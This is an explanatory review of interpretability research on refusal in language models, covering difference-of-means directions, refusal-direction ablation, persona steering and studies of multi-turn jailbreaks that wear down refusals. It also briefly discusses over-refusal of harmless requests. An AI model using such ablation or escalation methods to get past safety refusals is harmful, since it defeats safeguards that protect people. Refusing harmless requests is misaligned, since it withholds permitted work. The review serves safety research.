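The simplest way to find a concept in hidden states is to compare two averages. Researchers run a model on many harmful requests and many harmless ones, and record the hidden state at the same layer and position each time. They then subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1:

v = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖

Here m₁ is the average hidden state for harmful requests, m₀ is the average for harmless ones, and v is the difference-of-means direction. The reading for a new hidden state h is its projection, h·v. Real hidden states have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If m₁ is (4, 5) and m₀ is (1, 1), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average then has a reading of 6.4 and the harmless average has a reading of 1.4. A new hidden state of (2, 1) has a reading of 2.0, close to the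 harmless average.

A probe can detect information in a model's hidden states that the model may not use. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a readout that predicted fairly well how settled a model was on its next action (rank correlation 0.77), but changing the same hidden states did not reliably make the model choose the action the researchers intended.

Steering tests whether a direction affects the model's behaviour. Researchers either add the direction to the hidden state, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength, or remove it, giving h − (h·v)v. Removing v from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a reading of zero. If the behaviour changes much more with v than with a random direction, then v can influence that behaviour. But steering, like switching off heads, can produce hidden states that never occur in normal use. *There Is More to Refusal in Large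 Language Models* (2026) therefore treats steering as a test of whether a direction is relevant, not as proof that it mediates refusal.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction in the hidden states that they could remove to suppress refusals of harmful requests, or add to cause refusals of harmless ones.

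In a later replication, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that removing the refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% but did not eliminate them. When the model refused harmless requests, its hidden states overlapped with those for requests it granted. A low reading on the refusal direction therefore does not guarantee that a model will comply.

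### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

A direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture, because models refuse most harmful requests and comply with most harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by studying harmful requests that a model complies with and harmless ones that it refuses.

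*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* examines hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn. At the first position, the hidden states for harmful requests that the model granted resembled those for other harmful requests. At the second, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model granted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. Harmfulness therefore seems to be readable at the end of the request, and refusal a few tokens later. Deleting the markers made refusals of harmful requests much less common, which suggests that the decision to refuse partly forms at those markers.

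In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. But adding either one could make the model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues used another test to distinguish their effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction apparently makes the model more likely to use words of refusal such as "No", even when that answer means that a harmful request is safe.

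A conversation could therefore weaken safety by lowering the harmfulness reading, the refusal reading or both.

### Two studies of escalating conversations

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) examined five escalating conversations, each ending in a harmful reply. (A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model past its refusals.) They kept the final reply identical and varied how many earlier exchanges came before it. A classifier then used the hidden state of each token in the reply to label that token harmful or harmless.

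The classifier generally labelled fewer tokens harmful as the context included more of the conversation. Adding the first earlier exchange usually produced the sharpest drop. With the whole conversation in the context, the reply looked more like the harmless examples than the harmful ones. Replacing the conversation with a direct request for the same content raised the share of tokens labelled harmful again.

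Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, seem to have found the opposite. At each turn, they took the hidden state at the last token of the user's message and measured how well a harmfulness direction separated harmful conversations from harmless ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example has a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separation was substantially better in the middle and late turns than in the early ones.

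| | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Husieva and Alvarez |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3 8B and a version trained further to resist attacks | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B |
| Sample | Five conversations made by hand | Automatically generated conversations; 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals in the test set |
| Tokens read | The model's final reply | The end of the user's message |
| Comparison | A classifier trained on single exchanges | Directions from single requests and from the last turns of conversations |
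| Change over turns | The reply looks less harmful | Harmful and harmless conversations become easier to tell apart |

Both results need some caution. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their classifier on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges, and it labelled over 99% of the test tokens correctly. But they appear to have split individual tokens at random, which would put tokens from the same reply in both the training and test sets. They also included no long conversations in the training data. They acknowledge that the classifier may have learned to detect some difference other than harmfulness.

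For Husieva and Alvarez, a simple explanation for the better separation is that escalating users eventually state more openly what they want. To see where the signal came from, the researchers compared four contexts:

- the full conversation
- the latest message alone
- the user's goal stated directly after harmless filler turns
- the whole conversation merged into one user message

The full conversation gave the clearest separation, so the signal did not come only from the latest message. Some of the remaining signal may come from the conversation's style. The most successful directions were found by comparing the last turns of escalating conversations with those of ordinary dialogues, so they could partly detect escalation itself. Directions from the three escalation methods were also only weakly to moderately similar, as one would expect if each partly captured its method's style.

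Husieva and Alvarez also report that harmfulness was only weakly aligned with a "refusal-related" direction. This direction is based on comparing conversations that eventually produced a harmful reply with those that did not, according to an automatic score of the last reply. A conversation could end without a harmful reply even if the model never refused, for example because its answer was useless. Weak alignment is also common between unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. The result is consistent with the model encoding harmfulness and refusal separately, but it is not strong evidence that it does.

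### How both findings can hold

A user's message can be recognisably harmful at its last token even when a classifier labels the reply that follows as harmless. The result can also change within a few tokens. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in some models that reason before answering, the refusal score stays high for most of the reasoning, then drops sharply in the last few tokens before the answer.

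However, replies do not always look less harmful than requests. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied three kinds of attack on Llama 3.1 8B. Two of them lowered the harmfulness reading at the end of the request, but in all three, harmfulness was readable over the first 32 tokens of the reply, although only moderately in one. Because of this difference in position, the two findings about escalating conversations could both be true, but it does not explain why a long conversation makes a fixed reply look less harmful.

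The studies also measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a classifier with a fixed boundary, while Husieva and Alvarez measured how well the hidden states separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose that at the start of a conversation, harmful requests score 8 on some direction, harmless ones score 2, and the classifier's boundary is 5. If a long conversation lowers these scores to 4 and 1, the classifier labels every request harmless, but AUROC is still 1 because the harmful requests always score higher.

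A fixed direction can also miss information that is still present in the hidden states. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) reports this in models that run the same layers several times to process text. After one run, a probe trained at that stage separated harmful from harmless requests with scores of 0.960 to 0.982 in three models, where 1 is perfect. The refusal direction taken from the final run scored lower on the same hidden states, at 0.880 to 0.966.

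A direction's apparent meaning can even reverse during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. After a replayed conversation in which the model made spiritual claims, false answers to questions about that subject looked true along this direction, and true answers looked false. Steering could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. These results concern truth rather than harm, but they make it risky to assume that a probe trained on single exchanges measures the same thing many turns later.

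### What the three accounts predict

Priming depends on resemblance between answers, so it should lower the refusal reading just before the reply but leave the harmfulness reading at the end of the user's message about the same. The refusal reading should fall more when the earlier replies have the same form as the next one.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* that the refusal reading in Llama 3 8B fell during escalating conversations, and that inserting earlier refusals reduced later compliance. Persona drift and instruction-following could also explain this pattern, because a refusal suggests both a careful character and a limit on what is allowed. A more distinctive prediction of priming is that the form of earlier replies affects later compliance, but none of these studies varied the form while keeping the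 content the same.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) ran a smaller test of whether answering one question weakens refusal of the next request. It put a harmless question on a related topic, with the model's answer, before each harmful request. The share of requests that activated a refusal-related signal fell from 93.0% to 89.5%. The odds of activation fell by a factor of about 1.6, close to the 1.67 that Mahowald and colleagues found for human priming without shared words. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the signal is not the same as an actual refusal. The added question alone could also have caused the drop.

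The persona account also allows harmfulness to stay readable in the model's hidden states, since an office wit can recognise a cruel joke and tell it anyway. It predicts that the model's character will change along with the refusal signal in those states, and that reversing the change in character will restore refusals. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) tested a similar idea with single requests. Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards a "compliant" persona cut refusals of harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42% of the replies counted as real compliance, and 56% were incoherent or otherwise broken.

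Removing the persona direction at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8%, but Zhong and Li had added the direction at the same layer, so removing it there largely cancelled the steering. Removing it two layers later is a better test, and it restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. The persona direction was nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, so steering did not simply subtract refusal. However, the persona direction was built from instructions to be compliant, which are close to the behaviour it is meant to explain. The persona direction was also nearly at right angles to the Assistant Axis, so a model could drift away from the Assistant without moving along the persona direction. Zhong and Li did not test whether ordinary earlier replies move a model along their direction.

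Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-playing explanation for their results. The readings switched back and forth when the model argued each side of a debate, and changed much less after it told a story. But the change was fairly narrow. In the spiritual conversation, the model's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about the subject, but only from 99.0% to 95.0% on general facts.

Of the three accounts, only the instruction-following account directly explains why the harmfulness reading would fall. Earlier turns can make an innocent purpose seem more likely, which makes the same words seem less harmful. Bullwinkel and colleagues' result fits this account if their classifier was measuring harmfulness. A constant harmfulness reading would not refute the account, though, because a model could treat a request as harmful but permitted. In that case, withdrawing permission should restore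 the refusal reading, but neither study tested this.

If the model's original instructions simply lose influence with distance, harmless filler should lower the refusal reading as much as an escalating conversation of the same length. Husieva and Alvarez had suitable filler conversations but used them to study harmfulness, not refusal.

### Separating earlier compliance from earlier content

Each exchange that Bullwinkel and colleagues added contained a user's message, the information in the model's reply, and the fact that the model had complied. Any of these could have changed the later reading. In one test, they blocked attention between the earlier replies and the final one. The harmful share rose clearly in some conversations and barely changed in others, so the earlier replies seem to have contributed in some cases. But the block removed both the replies' information and the evidence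 that the model had complied, so the test can't separate their effects.

In another test, they merged everything before the final reply into a single user message, so nothing marked the earlier replies as the model's own. The readings were almost identical. A transcript supplied by the user should be weaker evidence about the model's character than its own turns, so this result counts against persona drift as the cause of the change in harmfulness. It fits priming by content better, since the text is the same whoever wrote it. But Husieva and Alvarez found that merging the conversation generally made harmful and harmless conversations harder to separate, so turn boundaries may matter more for the user's message than for the reply.

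To separate the effect of compliance from that of content, researchers could plant either a compliant reply or a refusal that gives the same background information. They could then measure how the hidden states represent harmfulness at the end of the next request and refusal just before the reply. If only the refusal measurement differed, they could copy its value from one version into the other and see whether the model's answer changed. They would also need to vary the earlier replies one at a time, because the step where a failure becomes visible may not be the one that did most to cause it, as Li and colleagues point out in their study of replaced replies.
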